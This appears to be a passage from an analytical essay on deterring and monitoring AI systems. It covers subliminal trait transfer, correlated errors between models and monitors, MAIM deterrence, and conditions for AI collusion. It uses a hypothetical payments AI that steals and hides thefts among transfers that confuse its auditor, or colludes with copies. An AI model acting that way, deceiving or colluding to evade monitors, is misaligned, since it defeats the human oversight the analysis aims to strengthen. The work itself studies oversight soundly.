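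These individuals would compete for rewards, especially for detecting and denouncing one another's misconduct. The rewards might be memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, adds that AIs that grow and behave well could be rewarded with permission to reproduce, provided they divide into entities small enough to keep the competition fair. Humans would not have to define misconduct in advance. Brin also thinks the scheme could keep working after AI systems had outgrown human regulators, "because the watchers are made of the same stuff as the watched."

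The registered identity is the most useful part, since it gives an AI something to lose. A reputation restrains its owner only if a fresh start is expensive. The negotiating system in the table would lose 40 if suppliers stopped trusting it. If it could register under a new name at a cost of 5, it would lose at most 5, and its expected loss would be 1, less than its gain of 6. Brin prefers to tie identity to hardware because clever AIs might forge any identity that is only code, even one on a blockchain, and hardware is harder to fake.

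A kernel shows which registered AI vouches for a piece of work, but not what that AI is trying to achieve. If Anna and Betty each had a kernel and each was content for the other to succeed, the register would list two individuals, but a court would still have to punish both to deter either. An unregistered copy could also steal while the registered one kept a clean record.

Brin asks for more equality than the scheme needs. His main punishment is refusing to do business, which many weak parties can do to a strong one as long as it needs to trade with them. This punishment would fail against a self-sufficient AI. The rewards also work against equality, because each successful denunciation gives the denouncer more processing power. Brin's rule about dividing is meant to correct this, but an AI that preferred to stay large could decline to reproduce.

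The rewards for denunciation could also encourage false accusations. Suppose an accuser gains R if a judge upholds the accusation and loses F if the judge rejects it. If q is the chance that the judge upholds it, accusing is worthwhile when q × R > (1 − q) × F, or q > F/(R + F). With a reward of 10 and no penalty, any accusation with some chance of success is worthwhile. With a penalty of 30, an accuser needs more than a 75% chance. The penalty therefore discourages both false accusations and true ones that are hard to prove. Because the accusers are competitors, each also gains when a rival is punished, so they will accuse on weaker evidence than the formula implies.

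Brin's scheme depends on a judge who can tell true accusations from false ones. Brin declines to design the court, and the scheme is supposed to keep working when humans can no longer follow what the AIs are doing. By then, human judges might reward whichever accusations were most persuasive. A guilty AI could also offer a witness a share of its computing budget to keep quiet. That share might be worth more than the official reward, although the AI would have to bribe every witness. Brin agreed with a reader of his blog that competitive games need rules and referees, and he accepts that some AIs will try to cheat.

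Brin's reasons for the claim about "the same stuff" only require the watcher to be about as capable as the watched at the work in question. He argues that only AIs will be fast enough to catch other AIs cheating, and that it takes similar skills to expose a skilled manipulator. A tax inspector similarly has to understand accounts as well as the accountant does, but can have a different employer, training and temperament. In an earlier essay, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, Brin asks for rivals that are "just as smart" but have a "diversity of types, designs and minds".

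### Whether both sides must understand a threat in the same way

An agent responds to the punishment it expects, so p and L in the formula are its own estimates. If the payments system puts the chance of punishment at 10% when the true chance is 30%, it expects to lose only 5 and commits the theft. The others then have to carry out a punishment that an accurate estimate would have made unnecessary.

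Two classic accounts of conflict between states deal with this problem. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that to make a credible threat, a side needs the means to carry it out and must also communicate its resolve. It can often do so by limiting its own options so that backing down becomes difficult. The political scientist Robert Jervis described how biases distort leaders' views of each other's intentions, so that two states that don't want to fight can still become hostile.

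In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) looked for both patterns in AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, including one in which each model faced a copy of itself. On every turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at middling levels of escalation it exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne calls this interpretation projection, because GPT-5.2 favoured consistency and overlooked the possibility that its opponent was exceeding its signals on purpose. The other models also misread GPT-5.2, coming to rely on its restraint when it in fact escalated sharply in scenarios with deadlines.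 GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of the eight with deadlines.

Games between copies of the same model had mixed results, though one might expect copies to get along better if unlike models misread each other. Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, but they were using nuclear weapons by turn 4 and had finished the game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts and posturing. Two copies of Gemini crossed the nuclear threshold on the first turn. A player can understand a threat and still respond by trying to strike first. But each model played itself only once, and the different scenarios may explain some of the difference in results. The Claude game was about a rising power and a declining one, while the GPT-5.2 game was about the credibility of an alliance.

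Payne also reports that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, and after only 18% of moves that went as far as using tactical nuclear weapons. These figures measure whether a move made the opponent retreat, which is harder than discouraging it from acting in the first place. They also leave out any threat that worked so well that the opponent never tested it. The models had nothing at stake beyond the game, and they never chose even a minimal concession in it.

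The parties need to agree on which acts will bring punishment, and roughly how likely and how severe it will be. Even parties that think very differently may be able to do this if the rules and the record of enforcement are public. Suppose the office had a written rule that a system that makes an unauthorised transfer loses a week's computing budget, and a log of every time the manager had enforced it. The payments system could then estimate p and L without guessing at the other systems' characters.

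### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies deterrence to states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled such a system might dominate the others, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everybody. In both cases, rivals have reason to stop the project first. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open sabotage, attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers, because large AI projects are hard to protect and a single alarmed rival is enough to disable one.

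Mutual assured destruction threatens a state with retaliation after it attacks. MAIM relies mainly on making the project fail. If success is worth V, the attempt costs C and the rivals stop it with probability s, the attempt is not worthwhile when

(1 − s) × V < C.

If V is 1,000 and C is 50, the rivals must have more than a 95% chance of stopping the project. When the prize is as large as lasting dominance over other states, sabotage has to be almost certain to work, unless the rivals also threaten further punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for such threats, including against assets that have nothing to do with AI. A country with few data centres could then deter a country with many, so even here the two sides need not be exposed in the same way.

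The paper does recommend keeping each side's AI projects vulnerable, through agreements not to fortify data centres. It compares these with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. It also recommends that states make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, and keep AI chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which might not be deterred. Inspections would help to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets.

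*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this kind of deterrence regime risks military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues regard fortification as impractical, because building underground would take three to five times as long and would still leave a project open to insiders and hackers. That makes the objection less pressing, but developers could improve their defences against hacking without building underground.

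Secrecy and deterrence are also in tension. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in sabotage that leaves few signs, because it causes less diplomatic trouble, but they also say that each side's readiness to act must be common knowledge. A state that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary technical fault loses time but learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate. States would also have to agree on when a project becomes threatening, which is hard to judge from outside. If a lead of a few months can become decisive, rivals may feel they have to act before they are sure.

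### When the parties share a weakness

Punishment can work less well when all the systems are vulnerable in the same way. If all three office systems run in the same data centre, a power cut that disables the wrongdoer also disables the systems that would punish it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's attacker benefited in the same way when all its rivals shared a security flaw. If one copy finds a way to make a punishment harmless, such as hiding a backup, every other copy can probably use it too.

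AI systems can also pick up a weakness from each other during training. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student is then much more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

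This happened mostly when the teacher and student were fine-tuned from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. If two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output also tends to move it towards the other in unrelated respects. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related account, in which a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. Across ten traits, pushing a model's activity in that direction improved its predictions most reliably on text the same model had written.

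Later work found that traits can also pass between different base models, usually more weakly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two student models, one Qwen and one Llama, trained on the same million number sequences, which were written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, but smaller repeated runs showed the same gap.

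In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of small research models, and found some transfer in every condition. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a control group. With number data, 97% of students exceeded every control when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two Pythia models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% exceeded every control, and the typical rise was 0.8 points.

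The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared with another training method. In this method, the student writes the text, the teacher gives a probability for each possible next word, and the student learns to match those probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from a different model than from a teacher that shared its base. The preference passed partly because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues left these out of a version of the training, the effect shrank sharply.

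Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights alone. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of this addition and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it received the same instructions as in training and in only 13% when it received none, compared with 9% before training. This dependence makes the trait less dangerous in most settings but easier for a test to miss.

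If a disposition to ignore certain thefts can spread between models the way a fondness for cats does, an auditor trained on the payments system's output could acquire it from records that look harmless. An auditor with a different base model would be safer if it learned only from those records, but it might not be much safer if its developer trained it to match the payments system's output probabilities.

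## Whether a monitor should make different mistakes from the system it checks

An auditor that has picked up no bad dispositions from the payments system can still miss its thefts because both misread the same transfers. Engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago, when they began running several programs side by side so that one could compensate for another's faults.

### Why separately built programs fail together

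Spare parts protect a machine well if they break for unrelated reasons. If each of two pumps fails on one day in a thousand, independently of the other, both fail on about one day in a million. Spare copies of a program don't protect against its faults, because every copy fails on the same inputs. Some engineers therefore had several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and hoped their versions would fail as independently as the pumps.

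Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this hope is almost always mistaken. They imagine a large population of programmers who could write the program. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of them whose programs would fail on x, so it measures how hard that input is. If two programmers from this population work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs the programs will meet gives

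P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Here E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, and E[θ]² is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the difficulty varies from input to input. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic task the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

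Suppose auditors of a certain kind misjudge 1% of ordinary transfers, which make up 90% of the total, and 41% of confusing ones, which make up the other 10%. Their overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41, or 5%. If two such auditors made errors independently across all transfers, both would be wrong on 0.25% of them. But because the same transfers confuse both auditors, both are wrong on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.69%, nearly seven times as many, even if their errors are independent within each type of transfer. When one auditor makes a mistake, there is an 82% chance that the transfer was a confusing one, so the chance that the other is also wrong rises from 5% to 33.8%.

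This is correlated error, in which two systems fail on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. It doesn't require any contact between the auditors or their developers. Two rival companies with no data in common would still produce it if the same transfers were hard for both their models to assess.

Adding programs to a majority vote reduces failures, but by less than it would if the programs failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about one input in 5,000. Five such programs would bring the group's failure rate below one in a billion if their failures were independent, but it takes seventeen when inputs vary in difficulty by a plausible amount.

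A larger group does worse on some inputs. If 60% of the population would fail on an input, a majority vote of three fails 64.8% of the time, and a majority vote of a very large group almost always fails. The three office systems avoid this problem because any one of them can freeze a transfer, so a theft succeeds only if every auditor misses it. This rule also causes more false alarms, because a single mistaken auditor can freeze an honest payment.

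### Knight and Leveson's experiment

By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs were already in use. The Airbus A310 had two for its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways had two for its signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed. Nobody had properly tested whether such programs fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

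Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust. Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

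About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a line. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

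The experiment used a single small task, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every program. They also didn't conclude that extra programs are useless. They used the same results to calculate how groups of three would do by majority vote. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that these groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were still considerably worse than some single programs.

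### Choosing methods that fail in different places

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both programs come from the same population, and any differences between them arise by luck. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a manager makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

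P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose one tenth of transfers confuse auditor A, as before, and a different tenth confuse auditor B. Each still has an average error rate of 5%, but both are wrong on only 0.09% of transfers (0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.41 × 0.01), compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent and 1.69% for two auditors of the same kind.

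Littlewood and Miller proved only that a negative covariance is possible. Littlewood and colleagues thought nobody could yet justify assuming one in a real application. The more modest lesson is that methods with different weaknesses will fail together less often than methods with the same ones, if average error rates stay the same.

Auditors that make different mistakes are most useful when an objection from any one of them is enough to trigger a review. Suppose three rare kinds of theft, X, Y and Z, each make up 2.5% of all thefts. One auditor can't detect X or Y, another can't detect Y or Z, and the third can't detect X or Z, so each misses 5% of thefts. If any one of them can freeze a transfer, they miss nothing, because one auditor can detect each kind. If they decide by majority vote, they miss all three kinds, or 7.5% of thefts, because two of the three auditors miss each kind. Three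 identical auditors that each miss 5% of thefts would still miss only 5% in a vote.

### How often language models are wrong together

Researchers can measure the mistakes that language models share by giving many models the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. This matters for a monitor that works by comparing answers, because it raises an alarm whenever the answers differ, even if both are wrong.

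On the leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the larger leaderboard they did so 42% of the time, against about 13%. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters to a manager, because if two auditors are tempted by the same wrong answer, neither will flag it.

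Models from the same company had more similar errors, as did models with the same basic architecture and models that were more accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared developer added about two percentage points to the rate of agreement, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in one of the models added about five. Models from different companies can also make very similar errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

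Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a more refined way. Two accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

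The observed agreement on a question is the sum, over all the options, of the probability one model gives an option times the probability the other gives it. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their observed agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

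For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always fully confident. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for right answers plus 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 for wrong ones, or about 65%. If they agree on 75% of questions, κ is about 0.28. An older measure, error consistency, counted two different wrong answers as agreement, so it overstated how alike some pairs were.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which gives little support to Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that good models fail only on hard questions and therefore fail on the same ones. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. That would fit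 Hubinger's forecast that developers will end up with much the same systems, though Goel and colleagues call their analysis of causes preliminary.

Some of the trend may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and the test will count this as a shared mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

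The models in both studies are now old, but newer results look similar. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge the same items, about a thousand in all. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independence predicts fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent judges:

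n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For nine judges this comes to 2.18. At the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors are probably only part of the reason, since a vote also counts weak models as much as strong ones. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, including nearly all of those the majority got wrong, so a manager who looked into every disagreement would have had a chance to find nearly all of the majority's mistakes.

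### What happens when a model judges or teaches a similar one

A model that judges another's answers without an answer key can rely only on its own knowledge. If both models make the same mistake, the judge marks a wrong answer as correct, and if only the judge is mistaken, it marks a correct answer as wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An auditor like this would accept too many of a weak system's wrong answers and reject too many of a strong system's correct ones.

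Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on the answers of 39 models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model was clearly better, at 51% to 41%. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The effect extended to models from other families that made similar mistakes, so excluding a judge's relatives would not remove it.

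Differences between models also helped in training. Goel and colleagues had small teacher models label examples and trained larger student models on the labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the teachers' 79.2%. Part of the gain came from the student's own knowledge, which the training brought out, and the rest came from things only the teacher knew. Students gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, a link that weakened but remained once the researchers allowed for the gap in accuracy.

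In the subliminal learning experiments, hidden traits usually passed most easily between models with the same base. Both results favour a teacher unlike its student, because such a teacher tends to pass on more knowledge and fewer hidden traits. Goel and colleagues point out that they have shown only a correlation. Proving that similarity causes the bias or the smaller gains would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

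### Whether mixing model families helps

The obvious remedy is to take the auditor from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on 15 models from five families. Pairs of models judged the same claims, and the researchers counted false agreements, in which both accept a claim that is false. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of false agreement is

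FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two auditors' errors were independent, both would be wrong at a rate of p₁p₂, the product of their individual error rates. The rest of the joint error rate comes from correlation. For the two auditors that each had a 5% error rate and were both wrong 1.69% of the time, the correlation between their errors is about 0.30.

The error rates of two models, p₁ and p₂, limit how often the models can falsely agree, even if the correlation between their errors is unknown. The rate of false agreement can't exceed the lower of the two error rates, and it can't be less than p₁ + p₂ − 1 or less than zero. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it could be anywhere from zero to 5%, and it would be 0.5% if the errors were independent. We therefore can't tell much about how well one model checks the other from their accuracy alone.

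Gorbett and colleagues judged each model by its output, meaning how likely it was to answer "yes" when asked whether a claim was true. Models that give the same wrong answer might still differ internally, so the researchers also used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones by a model's internal activity. They set the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did, so that neither method had an advantage from accepting more. The models wrongly agreed on 13.3% of false claims when judged by outputs and 9.1% when judged by probes.

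The probes, which look inside the models, were better auditors because they were more accurate, not because their mistakes were more independent. The false agreement expected from independent mistakes fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%.

The researchers then used two kinds of probe to compare pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. A mass-mean probe compares a claim with the average true claim and the average false one, and a logistic probe fits the line that best separates true claims from false ones.

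| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing model families made errors less correlated, but false agreement fell by less than a percentage point with one probe and rose by half a point with the other. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so cutting the correlation by a quarter can't reduce false agreement very much. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. That gain disappears if the model from the other family accepts 26% of false claims instead of 20%.

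Two of the five families in the experiment had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. When the researchers left them out, mixing families reduced false agreement by about one point with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic probes. The one-point reduction was no longer clear among models of similar size.

False agreement varied far more than this between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, depending partly on the kind of claim. A manager would therefore learn more by testing a proposed auditor alongside the system it will audit than by asking who made the auditor. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about two fifths of the better one's mistakes, because both probes made the rest.

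Testing whether two models make the same mistakes normally requires claims whose truth the tester already knows. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share a mistake. Counting these cases gives a minimum for false agreement without an answer key. If both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs of claims, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the method detects 6 of the 10 shared mistakes.

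In the other four cases the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as two models agreeing on the truth. The more consistent a model is, the more of its mistakes will be of this kind. The method is therefore least informative about the most consistent models, which are the ones we would most like to use as auditors.

The experiment used short claims that the models had not written, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it. An auditor with time to investigate might do better. But the errors might overlap more when one model audits another's work, which the researchers have not yet tested.

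### A stronger monitor or a more different one

An auditor chosen for being different may be worse at the job. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner partly because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between the software and system engineers. That communication was an important protection against mistakes in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a pair of programs made by different methods can be less reliable than a pair made by the better method alone.

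The earlier example shows how much accuracy one might give up for a monitor that makes different mistakes. Two auditors of the same kind were each wrong on 5% of transfers, but when one was wrong, the other was also wrong 33.8% of the time. An auditor whose errors were unrelated to the first auditor's would catch just as many of the first auditor's mistakes even if it were wrong on 33.8% of all transfers.

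Real auditors are never completely unrelated, so the comparison has to include some correlation. Suppose the payments system accepts a proportion p of forged invoices, and a monitor that checks the same invoices would accept a proportion q. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, dividing the formula for false agreement by p gives the share of the payments system's errors that the monitor misses:

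share missed = q + ρ√(q(1 − q)) × √((1 − p)/p).

If the payments system accepts 10% of forged invoices, the last square root is 3. The table compares four monitors for such a system. The correlations in the last two rows are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found with mass-mean probes.

| Monitor | Forgeries it would accept | Correlation with the payments system | Share of the system's errors it catches |
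|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, nearly a copy | 5% | 0.60 | 56% |
| Weaker, very different | 20% | 0.10 | 68% |
| Strong, same family | 5% | 0.36 | 71% |
| Weaker, different family | 20% | 0.26 | 49% |

The weaker monitor catches more forgeries if the strong one is nearly a copy of the payments system and the weaker one is very different. Its advantage disappears if its correlation rises from 0.10 to 0.20, or if it accepts 30% of forgeries instead of 20%. With the correlations the researchers measured, the strong monitor clearly does better. If a monitor from the same family as the payments system accepts 5% of forgeries, one from a different family would have to accept fewer than about 7.7% to beat it. So a slightly weaker monitor from another developer may be worth having, but a much weaker one probably isn't.

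A weaker monitor will usually also raise more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoices are forged, and the payments system accepts 10 of the forgeries. The strong near-copy catches between five and six of these, and the weaker, very different monitor catches about seven. But if both monitors misjudge genuine invoices as often as forged ones, the near-copy flags 495 genuine invoices for the manager to check, and the weaker monitor flags 1,980. A manager who has to read nearly 1,500 more invoices to find one more forgery may soon stop reading them carefully.

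Gorbett and colleagues also found that general skill at judging claims was more useful for finding the mistakes two models share than training aimed at those mistakes. They trained one detector on the internal activity of both models specifically to pick out false agreements. Given one false agreement and one claim that both probes had rightly accepted, it could tell which was which about 82% of the time. Ordinary logistic probes, trained only to tell true claims from false, were right about 90% of the time.

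Making different mistakes matters more as the audited system improves. If the payments system accepts 1% of forged invoices instead of 10%, the last square root in the formula rises from 3 to about 10. A monitor that accepts 5% of forgeries, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.30 with the system's, would then catch only 30% of the system's errors, down from 75%. Fewer forgeries get through in total because the better system makes fewer errors, but the monitor would accept most of the forgeries that system still accepts. If models' errors also grow more alike as models improve, as Goel and colleagues found, a monitor that works well today could become much less useful even if its own error rate stays the same.

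A manager can use more than one monitor. If any one monitor can freeze a payment, adding a different one to a strong one can only increase the number of forgeries caught, though it also adds false alarms. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends combining different kinds of check, such as human review and fixed rules, as well as models with different training. A rule that freezes any payment to an account not on the list of approved suppliers is much less intelligent than a language model, but a forgery's persuasiveness has no effect on it, and its false alarms are easy to clear up. It would also have caught the thefts in the office, because the money went to an account that belonged to no supplier.

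All these figures are for honest mistakes, which occur where a system is confused, but a system that steals on purpose can choose where to hide its thefts. In the first example, the auditor misjudged 5% of transfers overall but 41% of the confusing ones, so a thief that hid its thefts among the confusing transfers would escape about eight times as often as one that stole at random. If the auditor is a copy of the thief, the thief can find those transfers by checking which ones it finds confusing itself, but with a very different auditor it would have to find them by trial and error, and each failed attempt could get its payments frozen.

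## How likeness helps AI systems collude

A thief that can't tell which transfers will confuse its auditor can instead try to get the auditor to knowingly ignore the theft. Such collusion defeats a check no matter how accurate the auditor is, and it may be easier to arrange between two copies of the same model than between two unrelated models.

### What makes collusion easy or hard

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and pairs each with an opposite that makes it harder.

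| | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Few | Many |
| If one party defects | The scheme can survive | The scheme fails |
| Likeness | Similar parties, for example with shared histories and objectives | Diverse parties, for example with opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any two parties can talk freely | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and mostly hidden |
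| Knowledge of these circumstances | Everyone has it and knows that the others do | The parties lack it |

Similarity is only one of the six factors, and some of the others can take its place. Each party to a scheme needs a reason to expect the rest to keep to it. A system may expect this because it can guess what its copy will do, but a conversation or a long history of dealing with each other could also give it a reason.

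In Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses an example to show the many ways agents can collude. Every day, each of two agents has a chance to steal a cookie. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent stops it, the thief loses 2 and the agent that stopped it gains 1. Each therefore has a reason to stop the other, but both will steal every day if each can credibly promise to interfere only if the other does. If they can't make promises, each can let the other steal as long as the other does the same, and retaliate if it doesn't. If they meet only once, they may still collude by talking, reading each other's reasoning or simply knowing how the other thinks.

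One obstacle to collusion can also make up for the weakness of another. Drexler accepts that copies might collude, and recommends treating any number of copies as a single source of information. But some of the obstacles work on copies too. Copies can't agree on a plan that depends on new information unless they can exchange it, and they will struggle to act at the same moment without a common clock. Investigators can also restart a copy from a saved state many times and vary what it sees, which makes lying riskier for it. In the office, the most useful obstacle is probably that either auditor can freeze a transfer, so the thief needs both to stay silent.

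Drexler thinks most of these obstacles add little burden, because designers have other reasons to want them. Several different models will propose better plans than one, and different critics will find more faults. Researchers disagree about how much likeness contributes to collusion beyond the other conditions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between pricing agents weaken collusion, while *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites an earlier study in which mixing models did not reliably disrupt it.

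### Cooperating without talking

Suppose the payments system and the software system have both stolen money. The manager suspects this and separately offers each a reward for reporting the other. They can't communicate, and each decides once. Each cell lists the payments system's payoff first and the software system's second.

| | Software stays silent | Software reports |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
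| Payments reports | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each system scores higher by reporting, whether the other stays silent (5 instead of 3) or reports (1 instead of 0), yet both score higher if both stay silent than if both report. Game theorists call silence "cooperation" and reporting "defection", terms that take the prisoners' point of view. The manager, like the police in the original story, wants both systems to defect, although most discussions of the game treat cooperation as the good outcome.

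In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that two sufficiently rational players would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. They face the same problem and reason equally well, so they will reach the same answer. That rules out the outcomes in which they act differently, and mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Hofstadter called this superrationality. It needs no message, promise or second meeting, only each player's confidence that the other reasons in the same way.

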